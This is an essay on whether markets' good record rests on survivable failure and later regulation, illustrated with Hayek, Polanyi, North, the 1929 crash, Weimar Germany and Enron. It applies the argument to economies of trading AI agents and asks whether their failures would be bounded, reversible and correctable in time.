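# Survivable Failure and After-the-Fact Regulation: A Hidden Condition of Benign Markets, and Whether AI Agent Economies Meet It

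## The claim and five tests for it

Market economies have, on the whole, served the people who live in them. One account attributes this partly to survivable failure and after-the-fact regulation. A failure is survivable if society keeps the people, wealth and institutions it needs to recover and change the rules. After-the-fact regulation is that change of rules. Markets have crashed and produced frauds and monopolies, but the societies that suffered these failures usually recovered, and their legislatures then wrote laws meant to prevent a repetition.

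The account matters for economies of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, spending money or dealing with others, with little human direction. An AI agent ecosystem is a population of such agents, with different owners or makers, that trade, compete or communicate with one another. If markets have worked well because of self-interest and competition alone, it is reasonable to expect an economy of agents to work well too. But if markets have also worked well because people survived failures and rewrote the rules afterward, that expectation depends on how large the agents' failures are and how fast anyone can correct them.

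### The invisible hand and spontaneous order

A benign market order is one in which self-interested, decentralized trade leaves most people better off without anyone having planned it. The best-known image of it comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith was writing about a particular merchant, who supports domestic industry for his own security and directs it toward the most valuable produce for his own gain. He wrote that an invisible hand leads this merchant "to promote an end which was no part of his intention". He qualified the claim, saying that this happens here "as in many other cases" and that the merchant "frequently" does more for society than he would if he tried to. Later readers dropped these qualifications. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets*, for example, presents the same sentence as a statement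 about free markets in general.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, turned the image into a theory. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he distinguished a made order, such as an army arranged for battle, from a spontaneous order, which results from many people's actions but no one's design. A market is a spontaneous order, and the people in it can form plans that mostly fit the plans of strangers. Because each person responds to circumstances he happens to know, the order draws on more knowledge than any single mind could hold. It is also harder to control than a made order. A government can shape its general character by changing the rules people follow, but cannot settle the details without damaging the process that produces them.

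Hayek drew his illustrations from physics as well as society. Iron filings scattered on paper above a magnet form chains along the lines of force. An observer can predict the general shape of the chains but not where any one filing will lie. In Hayek's theory, people, like the filings, need not know the rules they follow.

He was also clear that some regular behavior produces no order. Gas molecules obey simple laws and end in disorder. A society whose members attacked or fled from everyone they met would behave with perfect regularity but could not cooperate. Even the ordinary preference for a larger income over a smaller one, he wrote, "certainly would not be sufficient" to give the resulting order "a beneficial character". People must also observe rules about what they ought and ought not to do. Government may have to enforce some of these rules, because each person would gain by breaking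 a rule that everyone needs the others to keep.

### Why AI agents might inherit the good behavior of markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describes how agents could trade with each other. Two people want the same holiday lodging on the same dates, and each has a personal AI assistant. One person cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bargain until one gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that agents use among themselves. The assistant that yielded can spend the money later on a request that matters more to its user. The price carries information about both people's wishes, which helps the assistants settle the conflict.

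Hayek's work gives respectable support to the hope that a whole economy of such exchanges would turn out well. His example of the filings does not require the elements to be human. Agents respond to local circumstances, can represent a user's preferences in more detail than a hurried shopper would, and can haggle over matters too small for a person to bother with. Tomašev and colleagues think this could allow coordination on an unprecedented scale, including markets that direct large amounts of computing toward scientific or public goals.

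They do not expect the good outcome to arrive by itself. The present course, they forecast, will lead to an agent economy that nobody designed and that is highly permeable, meaning that events inside it can readily affect the human economy and vice versa. They warn that a collapse among agents could spill over, and cite the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares as a precedent. They add that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time and the guardrails have to be in place beforehand.

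The weak point in the hopeful reasoning is the second half of Hayek's theory, which concerns rules of conduct. An agent that seeks the best deal for its user has the preference for a larger return, but that does not give it the rules that make such a preference harmless. In human markets, people developed those rules over a long time, largely by finding out what happened without them.

### The argument, premise by premise

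The claim that survivable failure underlies the record of markets runs as follows.

1. Markets fail repeatedly.
2. Most of their failures were survivable.
3. The survivors learned from the failures and changed the rules.
4. The good record of markets depends partly on that survival and that learning.
5. A system without survivable failure and without correction therefore cannot borrow the record.

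Supporters and critics of markets agree that markets fail. The claim that most failures were survivable is about history, so only cases can settle it, and the evidence is biased in its favor because a society destroyed by a failure would leave few people to write its economic history. The claim that societies learned from their failures is too generous, since many survived and learned little. It holds for some survivors, the ones whose markets people now cite as examples.

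The word "partly" is important because other things also did much to make markets benign, including prices that convey scattered knowledge, competition between sellers, property and contract law, and ordinary honesty. The argument doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It requires only that survivable failure and later correction contributed enough for their absence to matter.

The condition must hold for the history of markets to be evidence that something new will behave well. Anyone who defends an agent economy on the ground that decentralized trade has usually worked out well is relying on a history full of repairs, and has to show that repairs will be possible again. Meeting the condition is not sufficient for a benign order, since a country could survive every crash, amend its laws after each one and still leave most of its people poor. An agent economy could also be benign without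 meeting the condition, if its designers foresaw its worst failures and blocked them in advance. A defender who relies on advance design needs evidence about the design, and the history of markets then gives little support.

### Hayek on law that cannot mend itself

Hayek is an unlikely source to cite in support of legislation. The Fraser Institute's *Legislation is distinct from law* (2022), a chapter of *Essential Hayek*, opens with his warning that the deliberate making of law is "more far-reaching in its effects even than fire and gun-powder". He thought people needed legislation but had not yet learned to keep it from doing great harm.

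Hayek nevertheless devoted part of the book to why law developed through court decisions sometimes needs correction by a legislature. Case law can reach a dead end that further court decisions will not correct, or will not correct "quickly enough". Judges who have moved the law some distance in one direction cannot easily go back when the results prove bad, because people have made contracts in reliance on the earlier decisions. Applying a better rule to those contracts would unfairly punish people for having trusted the law. A legislature can announce the new rule first and apply it only to what happens afterward. Court decisions also come one at a time, which may be too slow when circumstances are wholly new.

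Hayek thought, however, that bad rules most often arose because a particular class had controlled the development of the law and mistaken its own customary views for justice. His examples are the law between master and servant, landlord and tenant, creditor and debtor, and organized business and its customers. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, an essay on his politics, likewise concludes from the passage that law that develops gradually may come to favor a ruling elite, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only practicable remedy.

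He was writing about general rules of conduct, and he distrusted laws that aim at particular results for particular groups, so it would be wrong to count him as a supporter of financial regulators. But in his theory the market order rests on general rules that do not reliably correct themselves. That is enough to support the premise that the market order people admire has been corrected.

### Polanyi on speed

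Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian who disagreed with Hayek about nearly everything else, argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that a self-regulating market would destroy the society around it if nobody interfered, and that in practice people always did. His early example is the enclosure of English land under the Tudors and early Stuarts, when lords fenced fields and commons and turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosure raised the value of land and fed a growing wool industry, but it also emptied villages. The Crown tried to restrain it from the 1490s at the latest until the 1640s. Later historians judged the effort useless, since the enclosures went ahead anyway.

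Polanyi replied that the historians had misread its purpose. A law that fails to stop a change may still slow it, and the speed of a change often matters as much as its direction. Whether people driven off the land could find other work before they were ruined depended on how fast the change came compared with how fast they could adjust. In his view, England withstood the change only because the Crown slowed it enough for people to adjust. He contrasted this with Spain, where sheep farming expanded unchecked and the eroded soil never recovered.

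Polanyi described a nineteenth-century "double movement", in which markets expanded and a countermovement of protective laws checked them. England introduced factory inspection in 1833, Prussia in 1853, France in 1874 and 1883, and Austria in 1883. Workmen's compensation followed a similar course in the same countries between 1879 and 1899. Conservatives, liberals, Catholics and anticlericals all passed such measures, which Polanyi took as proof that they were responding to practical problems and not following a doctrine. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. He also counted central banking among the protective measures, because businesses needed protection too. A fall in prices that began in the monetary system could force sound firms to close.

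The liberal writers he opposed, including Herbert Spencer and Ludwig von Mises, accepted much of this history but drew the opposite conclusion. They attributed the protective laws to impatience, greed and shortsightedness, and thought the market would have solved its own problems if left alone.

Polanyi's comparison of countries is good evidence that the demand for protection was widespread and practical. It is weak evidence for his larger claim that society would otherwise have perished, because every country he compared had protection, so he had no control. The liberal case has the same defect. If legislators kept amending every industrial market that people remember as a success, we cannot tell from the record what would have happened without those amendments, and the argument about AI agents relies only on this point.

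### North on societies that adapt

Douglass North, an American economic historian, called the capacity for correction adaptive efficiency. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) distinguished it from allocative efficiency. An economy has allocative efficiency when its resources go to their best uses at a given moment, and adaptive efficiency when its institutions are flexible enough to survive shocks and change in response to them. North held that adaptive efficiency is the key to long-run growth. In *Understanding the Process of Economic Change*, North (2005) used the term for how well a society builds institutions that are productive, stable, fair and broadly accepted.

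North's history gives reason to doubt that societies learn easily. Most, he said in the lecture, got "stuck" with institutions that never supported trade between strangers on a large scale. Humanity took ten thousand years to learn how to make economies perform better, and in 1993 almost half of the world's population still had not learned it. People act on mistaken models of how things work, and the feedback they get is usually too poor to correct those models. Those with bargaining power write the formal rules, generally to suit themselves, and North remarked that where the rules reward piracy, pirate organizations will appear.

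North also wrote that self-interested parties cooperate when they expect to deal with each other again, know how the other side has behaved before, and are few in number. Large numbers of strangers who meet once need institutions to make cooperation worthwhile. An open market of AI agents could easily resemble this second situation more than the first, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that others can verify.

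North said that an economy that adopts another's formal rules will perform differently, because the informal norms and the enforcement do not come with them. This is his point most relevant to the conclusion that a new system cannot simply borrow the record. He also said that nobody knows how to create adaptive efficiency in the short run. *Understanding the Process of Economic Change*, a summary of the 2005 book published by the IEA, a British free-market institute, repeats the point about transplanted rules and adds that policies themselves can create novel situations, for which models drawn from the past are a poor guide.

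The starkest case is Russia after communism. In his foreword to Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that Russia received markets before its government had built the legal institutions they need. The economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from 2 percent to close to 50 percent. Stiglitz had taken a side in the dispute over these policies, and the collapse of the Soviet state would have hurt the economy under any policy. Still, Russia in the 1990s had both self-interest and private trade, but they did not bring the usual benefits.

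### How bankruptcy and limited liability keep private failure small

Two legal devices do much to make failure survivable. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. Bankruptcy is the procedure for a debtor who cannot pay. A court stops creditors from racing to collect, then either sells the remaining assets and divides the proceeds among the creditors or reduces the debts so that the business can continue.

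Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a bakery, which fails with debts of $200,000. She loses the $10,000 but keeps her house. Another baker buys the ovens cheaply at auction, and the creditors share the proceeds. The staff look for new jobs, and other people in the neighborhood learn that the street will not support a second bakery. Thousands of people can make such experiments every year because a failed one does not ruin the person who tried it. In the same foreword, Stiglitz called bankruptcy "a central part of modern capitalism". He criticized the International Monetary Fund for resisting defaults in the East Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, when it lent governments money to pay off foreign creditors while workers and small firms bore the cost.

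Both devices cap the owner's loss but not anyone else's. If the bakery burns down the block, limited liability still protects the investor, and the neighbors can recover only what the company and its insurer can pay. A business whose worst accident would cause damage far beyond its assets therefore has less reason to be careful than the size of that damage would suggest. For AI agents, the devices work only where a person or company is responsible for each agent and has enough assets within a court's reach to cover the damage.

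### The correction loop

When a failure is too large or too widespread for bankruptcy to contain, a legislature, court, regulator or other body has to change the rules. This body is the corrector. The correction loop runs from the failure through detection, diagnosis and rulemaking to enforcement.

An invented example shows the stages. A restaurant's refrigerator breaks down on a Wednesday, and nobody notices. On Friday forty diners eat spoiled chicken. By Monday a local doctor has seen enough of them to call the city health inspector, who finds the warm refrigerator on Tuesday. The city council then orders every restaurant to install a temperature alarm. The order takes effect four months later, and inspectors begin to fine kitchens that ignore it.

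The detection lag is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act knows of it. Here it is five days, from Wednesday to the doctor's call. The correction lag is the time from detection until a rule or remedy takes effect, here about four months. Throughout both lags, the same failure can happen again in another kitchen.

The loop has broken at every stage in the past. Detection depends on somebody having a reason to look. Polanyi observed that the trading classes of the nineteenth century had "no organ to sense the dangers" of exhausted workers, ruined neighborhoods and polluted rivers, because none of these reduced profits. Landowners and workers noticed the dangers first. Detection is even harder with new technology if David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, was right that people can steer an invention most easily before they know what it will do.

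Diagnosis can go wrong even when the damage is visible. According to Polanyi, people who lived through the Industrial Revolution blamed its misery on iron laws of wages and population, which later experience disproved. As Hayek and North explained, rulemaking stalls because courts move slowly and the people with the power to write rules may profit from the old ones. Enforcement of the Tudor laws against enclosure failed partly because lords packed the juries with their own servants. Some escaped the penalty for turning ploughland into pasture by driving a single furrow across the field.

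A society can also regulate in response to a harm and later forget what it learned. Polanyi thought the English civil war destroyed both the royal administration that had managed the enclosures and the public memory of why they had needed managing. When the factories came some 150 years later, the country failed to recognize the same kind of danger.

### The five tests

The five tests are whether a failure is bounded, reversible and visible, whether it is corrected before a worse one occurs, and whether it leaves the corrector intact. The paper again uses the restaurant as its example.

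| Test | What it asks | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Does the damage stop well short of what society can absorb? | Forty diners in one restaurant fall ill | A shared supplier poisons kitchens across the country |
| Reversible | Can people and institutions regain what they lost? | The diners recover within a week | Several diners die |
| Visible | Does someone able to act learn of the failure and its cause while it still matters? | A doctor calls the inspector on Monday | The poison takes twenty years to act, and nobody connects it with the meal |
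| Corrected before a worse one | Does the remedy take effect before a larger failure of the same kind? | Alarms are in place before the summer festival | The festival caterer has the same fault and serves thousands |
| Leaves the corrector intact | Does the body that changes the rules keep its powers, staff and independence? | The inspectors go on inspecting | The restaurant trade persuades the council to abolish the inspectorate |

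The tests apply to a failure and its aftermath, and a single event can pass some and fail others. A restaurant customer's death is irreversible for him and his family, but the city keeps what it needs to recover. Each case therefore needs two assessments, one for the victims and one for the society. Survivable failure, as defined above, concerns the society, so a market can have a good record even if a great many people died in the failures from which society learned.

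Design can help most with the boundedness test. Tomašev and colleagues propose partitions between agent markets and the rest of the economy, and perhaps a separate currency for agents, so that a collapse inside would do limited harm outside. They concede that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, since its value lies in dealing with the outside world. They also concede that no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on the choices of everyone who connects an agent to the outside world.

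The corrector's survival deserves separate attention because every later correction depends on it. Edward Seymour, Duke of Somerset, who governed England for the young Edward VI, denounced the enclosures. According to Polanyi, he lost his life in the landowners' reaction, which also led to the repeal of the laws against enclosure. Polanyi saw the same danger on a larger scale in the early twentieth century. Workers had gained influence over the state while employers controlled industry, each side used its power against the other, and the deadlock led to fascism. In his account, a long run of successful corrections ended with the loss of the institutions that had made them.

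### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the quantities relate to each other. They are not estimates for AI agents or anything else.

The first calculation puts a deadline on correction. Let L be the worst loss that one failure can cause today, C the largest loss that society can absorb, and d the number of months in which L doubles. After t months the worst possible loss is L × 2^(t/d). It reaches C at

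t = d × log2(C/L)

and the correction loop must close before then. If L is 1 percent of C and doubles every 4 months, C/L is 100, the logarithm is about 6.64, and the deadline falls after about 27 months. A detection lag of 6 months would leave 21 months for everything else.

If L starts at a tenth of 1 percent of C, the deadline moves only from 27 months to about 40. Doubling C, the loss society can absorb, adds only 4 months, or one doubling period. Slower growth helps far more. If L doubles every 8 months instead of every 4, the deadline moves from 27 months to 53, which fits Polanyi's point about the rate of change. The formula assumes that L doubles steadily, that the limit is known and that the first remedy works. The legislature has longer if growth stalls, but it needs time for a second remedy if the first fails.

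The second calculation concerns irreversible failure, on which Aaron Wildavsky and Nick Bostrom disagree. Wildavsky, a political scientist, defended trial and error as a way to become safer, while Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that it cannot work for disasters that leave no survivors. Suppose that one failure in 1,000 is irrecoverable and that failures are independent. Over 1,000 failures, the chance that at least one is irrecoverable is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Over 100 failures, the chance is still below 10 percent, so a society could survive a long series of accidents and wrongly conclude that accidents of this kind are always survivable.

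If people learn enough from every 100 failures to halve the chance that the next one is irrecoverable, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 failures falls from 63 percent to about 18 percent, and failures beyond the first 1,000 hardly raise it. Roughly half of the remaining risk comes from the first 100 failures, before anyone has learned anything.

Independence is the assumption that AI agents are most likely to violate, since many can run on the same model and share its faults. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 failures are recoverable or all are irrecoverable, and the chance of disaster drops to 1 in 1,000. But the disaster would then happen everywhere at once, with no smaller failure beforehand to learn from.

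## Crashes and frauds: the laws that followed 1929 and Enron

Much of the evidence that societies survive market failures and learn from them comes from two American episodes. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress wrote the laws that still govern the sale of shares. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, it rewrote the rules for company accounts. The order of events is clear in both cases, but it is harder to show that the laws addressed the causes of the crises.

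### From the crash to the Exchange Act

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' share prices, rose from 63 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929. Many buyers put down about 10 percent of the price and borrowed the rest against the shares. Richardson, Komai and colleagues, in *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, describe falls of almost 13 percent on Monday, October 28, and almost 12 percent the next day. The slide continued until July 1932, when the index stood at 41.22, 89 percent below its peak. It did not regain the peak until November 1954. The index leaves out dividends, and consumer prices fell in the early 1930s, so investors who held their shares recovered sooner. Buyers who had put down only 10 percent could not wait for a recovery, because a 13 percent fall wiped out their whole stake.

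The ABA Journal's *Oct. 29, 1929* puts the loss on the New York Stock Exchange by July 1932 at more than $74 billion. That was about 85 percent of the country's 1929 output, which American Heritage's *Bad Medicine* gives as $87.2 billion. By 1932 annual output had fallen to $42.8 billion, and unemployment rose from 3.2 percent in 1929 to 24.8 percent in 1933. The output figures are not adjusted for falling prices, and the actual volume of goods and services shrank by less, roughly a quarter.

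Congress took four and a half years to finish its response.

| Date | Step | Months since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 1929 | The Dow falls almost 13 percent | 0 |
| March 2, 1932 | The Senate authorizes an inquiry into stock market practices | 28 |
| January 1933 | The inquiry hires Ferdinand Pecora as chief counsel | 39 |
| May 27, 1933 | Securities Act | 43 |
| June 16, 1933 | Banking Act | 44 |
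| June 6, 1934 | Securities Exchange Act | 55 |

About half of that time passed before the Senate began to look. The inquiry then started from a doubtful diagnosis. President Herbert Hoover asked for it because he had heard that "bear raiders", speculators who sell shares to push prices down, were undermining his efforts to steady the market. He suspected the people selling in 1932, and not the bankers who had sold shares to the public in the 1920s. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, the first witness was Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, who told the senators that the exchange was "a perfect institution". (In 1938 Whitney went to prison for stealing from his clients.)

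The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)* reports that the senators learned little in the first eleven months of the investigation. Bankers refused to hand over records, and witnesses evaded questions. Pecora, a former deputy district attorney from New York, subpoenaed the records and had his staff read thousands of internal documents before he questioned anyone.

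His best-known witness was Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, the country's second largest. Mitchell was also a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so one of the boom's chief promoters helped govern an institution meant to restrain it. He admitted earning $1.2 million in 1929 and selling shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. He also admitted that the bank had lent to Cuban sugar interests, which were in default by 1927. The bank then issued $50 million in stock and, without telling the investors, moved the money to an affiliate that used it to buy control of the Cuban sugar industry.

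An investor named Edgar Brown described how the affiliate's brokers had persuaded him to exchange $225,000 in government bonds for a portfolio they managed. When prices slid in 1929 and he wanted to sell, they shamed him into holding on. He lost everything, and the bank refused him a loan while still lending to its own brokers without collateral.

Mitchell resigned, although the Senate Historical Office notes that he had broken no law. Pecora had mainly exposed conduct that the law allowed. The crash was visible within hours, but the public learned about the sugar loans only in early 1933, a detection lag of roughly six years.

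The Securities Act became law twelve weeks after Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933. Congress could move so fast because proposals already existed. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* describes a group of law professors and advisers, including Felix Frankfurter and James Landis, who had studied the collapse and prepared them. They modeled their proposals on state securities laws. The Act required issuers to register securities with the federal government and give buyers the information they needed to judge them. Bankers called this an overreach, while Frankfurter and William Douglas, a Yale law professor, thought it was too weak.

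The Exchange Act of 1934 went further. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made public companies report regularly, regulated trading by company insiders and prohibited fraud in the sale of securities. It also addressed the 10 percent deposits of the 1920s by letting the Federal Reserve limit how much people could borrow to buy shares. The Senate committee published its four-hundred-page report ten days after Roosevelt signed the Act. The report made no concrete recommendations for legislation because Congress had already acted.

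### Bank failures and the Depression

The crash alone was survivable. Richardson and colleagues credit the Federal Reserve Bank of New York with keeping the banks closest to the crash open by buying government securities, lending freely to commercial banks and cutting its interest rate. The crash still hurt manufacturing and employment, but by the autumn of 1930 a recovery seemed near.

Then the banks began to fail. Federal Reserve History's *Great Depression* dates the first panics to that autumn and a nationwide crisis to the autumn of 1931. Depositors who feared for their savings withdrew them, which brought down banks that might otherwise have survived. According to American Heritage, the Federal Reserve made matters worse by keeping interest rates high while the money supply shrank by a third, as did Congress with a large tax increase in 1932. Richardson and colleagues write that even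 before the crash, the Federal Reserve's attempt to restrain speculation had pushed foreign central banks to raise their own rates and tipped economies around the world into recession.

On this history, the Securities Act and the Exchange Act remedied a real wrong but not the main cause of the Depression, since an honest prospectus does not stop a bank run. The Banking Act of 1933 came closer to the cause. It separated commercial banks from investment firms and created federal deposit insurance, which left insured depositors little reason to join a run. More than 9,000 banks failed in the four years before the insurance began in January 1934, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Deposit insurance does not explain the whole drop, because in March 1933 the government had closed every bank and let only those it judged sound reopen. Still, the insurance law, which Congress passed more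 than two and a half years after the panics began, is the best evidence from the period that a law written after a crisis can fix a cause.

### The same slump in Germany

The United States kept what it needed to recover and change the rules. Germany suffered a slump of similar depth and did not.

Doerr, Gissler and colleagues note in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* that German industrial output fell by 40 percent and that a third of the workforce was unemployed by 1933. Among the major industrial countries, only the United States had a comparable decline. Germany's banking crisis began with losses at Nordwolle, a large textile firm whose managers had speculated badly and hidden the losses in a Dutch shell company. Its main creditor, Danatbank, had lent it the equivalent of 80 percent of the bank's equity. The losses came to light in May 1931, Nordwolle went bankrupt in June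 and Danatbank failed in July. Depositors then ran on other banks, and the banks closed for three weeks.

Doerr and colleagues compared cities where Danatbank had done much business before the crisis to cities where it had not. City incomes fell by 14 percentage points on average, and by a further 7.8 points in the exposed cities. Exposure to the bank also raised the Nazi vote by as much as 2.9 points between September 1930 and July 1932, about 15 percent of the party's average gain. In cities with a history of anti-Semitism, the effect was about 6 points. The exposed cities had not favored the Nazis more than other cities at earlier elections, so the difference is unlikely to reflect older political habits.

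Hardship explains only part of the effect. Dresdner Bank also failed and did similar economic damage, but its failure brought no such surge in Nazi votes. The press and the Nazis had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt. The Nazis presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance, and voters accepted this false explanation.

The study measures the extra votes in places that one bank's failure hit hardest. It cannot show how Germany would have voted without a banking crisis, and a few percentage points in some cities were not enough on their own to make Hitler chancellor. But it supports, with much better data, Karl Polanyi's view that an economic breakdown can destroy the institutions that would have repaired it. On March 23, 1933, less than three weeks after Roosevelt's inauguration, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws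 without parliamentary approval.

The size of the economic loss therefore did not determine whether the Depression was survivable. Germany also had the dispute over war reparations, a central bank short of reserves and a violent party ready to exploit the distress. The American Depression was a failure that society survived, but nobody could have known in 1931 that it would be, judging from the figures for output and jobs.

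### Enron, WorldCom and Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. It had overstated its profits and concealed its debts. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, explain two of its methods. It recorded energy contracts at their supposed market value when no market quoted a price, so it could largely choose the value itself. The accounting rules permitted this. It also created separate entities to keep liabilities off its balance sheet. In November 2001 Enron corrected its results back to 1997, so investors had relied on false figures for about four years.

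WorldCom, a telephone company, announced in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made it look profitable. Investigators later estimated the fraud at about $11 billion. Its bankruptcy on July 21, 2002, was then the largest in American history.

Enron's shares had traded at about $90 in August 2000 and were worth less than a dollar when it filed for bankruptcy. The company dismissed some 4,000 employees within days. Many had put more than half of their retirement savings into Enron shares, so they lost most of their savings along with their jobs. Shareholders who sued later recovered about $7.2 billion, roughly a tenth of the company's peak value, mostly from banks that had helped Enron. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, also collapsed. But there was no run on the banks, and the American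 economy grew in 2002.

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy and nine days after WorldCom's. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally. Managers had to assess the internal controls meant to catch errors and fraud, and an outside auditor had to check that assessment. The Act also created a public board to oversee auditors. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, because an auditor who earns large consulting fees from a client has reason not to offend it. It also protected whistleblowers and raised the penalties for destroying documents.

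The correction was still incomplete when the Act was signed, because the requirement to assess internal controls did not apply to large companies until November 2004, nearly three years after Enron failed.

Even so, Congress acted within 8 months of Enron's collapse, compared with 43 months after the 1929 crash. It was faster partly because the laws passed after 1929 had already created the SEC and required companies to publish accounts. WorldCom also renewed the pressure for reform, which had begun to fade after Enron. The House had passed a weaker bill in April 2002, but the tougher Senate bill made slow progress until WorldCom's announcement. The Senate then passed it within three weeks.

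### Three centuries of crashes and laws

The laws that followed the 1929 crash and Enron could be exceptions. Banner, in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, studied three hundred years of English and American securities markets and concluded that most major new regulation came directly after crashes. Share prices in England fell in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules in the early 1720s and in 1733–34, 1746, 1756, 1771 and 1773. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after a crash that year.

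Banner, a legal historian, argues that regulation follows crashes because much of the opposition to it disappears when prices fall. People have distrusted speculators for as long as securities markets have existed. Critics called share trading gambling, or complained that it took money and labor away from useful work. These complaints have little effect while prices rise, because too many people are making money. When prices fall, former enthusiasts become critics too.

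He also found little sign that new technology leads to new regulation. Traders quickly adopted faster stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone, but none of these led to a burst of new securities laws. If that holds for AI agents, legislators are unlikely to write rules for agent markets merely because the agents are new or fast.

Banner calls the pattern a trend and not a rule. One exception in his own dates is the long fall of 1758–62, which led to no proposal on his list. Regulation can also come before a crash. Hail and colleagues point out that Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted the forming of companies, in June 1720, about three months before the South Sea Bubble burst.

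Hail and colleagues tested the pattern more formally. They searched newspapers, histories and legal records in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 and consulted local experts. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, 888 of them accounting scandals in the strict sense, and 1,081 regulations, 613 of them accounting regulations. They left out general financial crises, so the data bear more on failures like Enron's than on those like the crash of 1929. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed its design before anyone knew the results.

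Their method asks whether one series of events helps to predict another after taking account of the second series' own past. Economists call this a Granger causality test. For each country and year, Hail and colleagues recorded whether a scandal came to light and whether a new regulation passed. They then estimated

chance of regulation this year = f(scandals in the past three years, regulations in the past three years, national income, inflation, country)

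and ran the same equation with scandals as the outcome. If past scandals raise the chance of regulation even after the equation allows for past regulation, then scandals lead regulation in time. This is prediction, and something else could still cause both.

They found that scandals precede regulation. In a typical country, the chance of a new regulation in a given year was 16 percent after three years without a scandal and 22 percent after three years with a scandal in each. They also found that regulation precedes scandals, and this effect was larger. The chance of a scandal was 21 percent after three years without new regulation and 35 percent after three years with new regulation in each.

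| | None in the past three years | One or more in each of the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| Past scandals and the chance of a new regulation | 16% | 22% |
| Past regulations and the chance of a new scandal | 21% | 35% |

The first result, that regulation tends to follow scandals, is much weaker than the stories of 1929 and Enron suggest. It mostly disappears when the data include only accounting scandals and accounting rules. It holds for the period after 1945 as a whole but not for earlier years, and neither effect is detectable after 1970, when scandals and regulation both became so common that the test has little power. It is also clearer in emerging markets than in developed ones, where past scandals did not significantly raise the chance of regulation.

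Hail and colleagues conclude that the second result casts doubt on the idea that regulation serves the public interest, but they offer several explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Firms may move their misconduct to areas that a new rule does not cover, or a rule may backfire. A rule can also create scandals by defining an offense. American companies had treated bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until 1977, when Congress made such bribery a crime after investigations into the practice. The SEC brought 8 cases in the first ten years and more than 50 within twenty.

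The data also show the number of scandals but not their size. If a law replaced one ruinous fraud with three small ones, the count would rise even though society was better off. The argument about survivable failure depends more on the size of the worst fraud than on the number of frauds.

Other historical evidence is more favorable to regulation. Toms (2019), in *Financial scandals*, counted 14 corporate scandals involving British railways in the nineteenth century, all before 1868, when Parliament required railways to publish detailed accounts in a standard form. He also found that newspapers in Britain and the United States reported relatively little fraud from about 1940 to 1970, which he attributes partly to the accounting and auditing reforms of the 1930s. Those reforms took more than one attempt. Even after the two securities acts, the drug company McKesson & Robbins invented $17 million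 of assets in Canada, and its auditors approved the accounts. The SEC investigated, and new auditing standards followed.

Toms gives other reasons for the quiet decades, such as managers depending less on the stock market for money. Fraud also revived after 1970. The fourteen railway scandals are a small sample, from an industry whose wildest years were already over. The evidence shows that such laws can work, but not that they usually do.

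### Objections to laws made in a crisis

Mahoney, in *Wasting a Crisis*, objects that the New Deal laws rest on a false account of what went wrong. After a crisis, he argues, politicians blame market misconduct and lax regulation to draw attention away from their own policy mistakes. He holds that lax regulation was not a substantial cause of the financial troubles of the 1930s, that most of the resulting rules did little good, and that many helped the largest financial firms gain market share. The most effective reforms, in his view, strengthened existing legal rules. He finds a similar pattern in Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis of 2008.

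Much of this fits the evidence on the Depression. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) quotes a history of congressional inquiries, which says that the hearings produced "a string of villains" and turned complicated economic problems into moral ones. Learning about Mitchell's tax arrangements, for example, did not help senators understand why banks were failing in small towns. If crisis laws also entrench the largest firms, they strengthen the interests that will resist the next correction.

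Mahoney's objection is weaker as an account of the securities laws themselves. National City's investors did not know where their money went, and the Securities Act gave later investors a right to such information. That reform was worth making even if secrecy did not cause the Depression. The false story also does not explain deposit insurance, which dealt with bank runs. The objection is strongest against the assumption that a society that passes a law after a crisis has understood the crisis.

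In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano reviewed research on several of the act's requirements, including independent audit committees and the ban on consulting by auditors. She concluded that the research mostly gave no reason to expect them to work. She also criticized Congress for passing the act in an emergency with little debate, and for adopting ideas that were already circulating before the scandals. She proposed making the requirements optional, and in later work she recommended that crisis laws expire unless legislators review and renew them.

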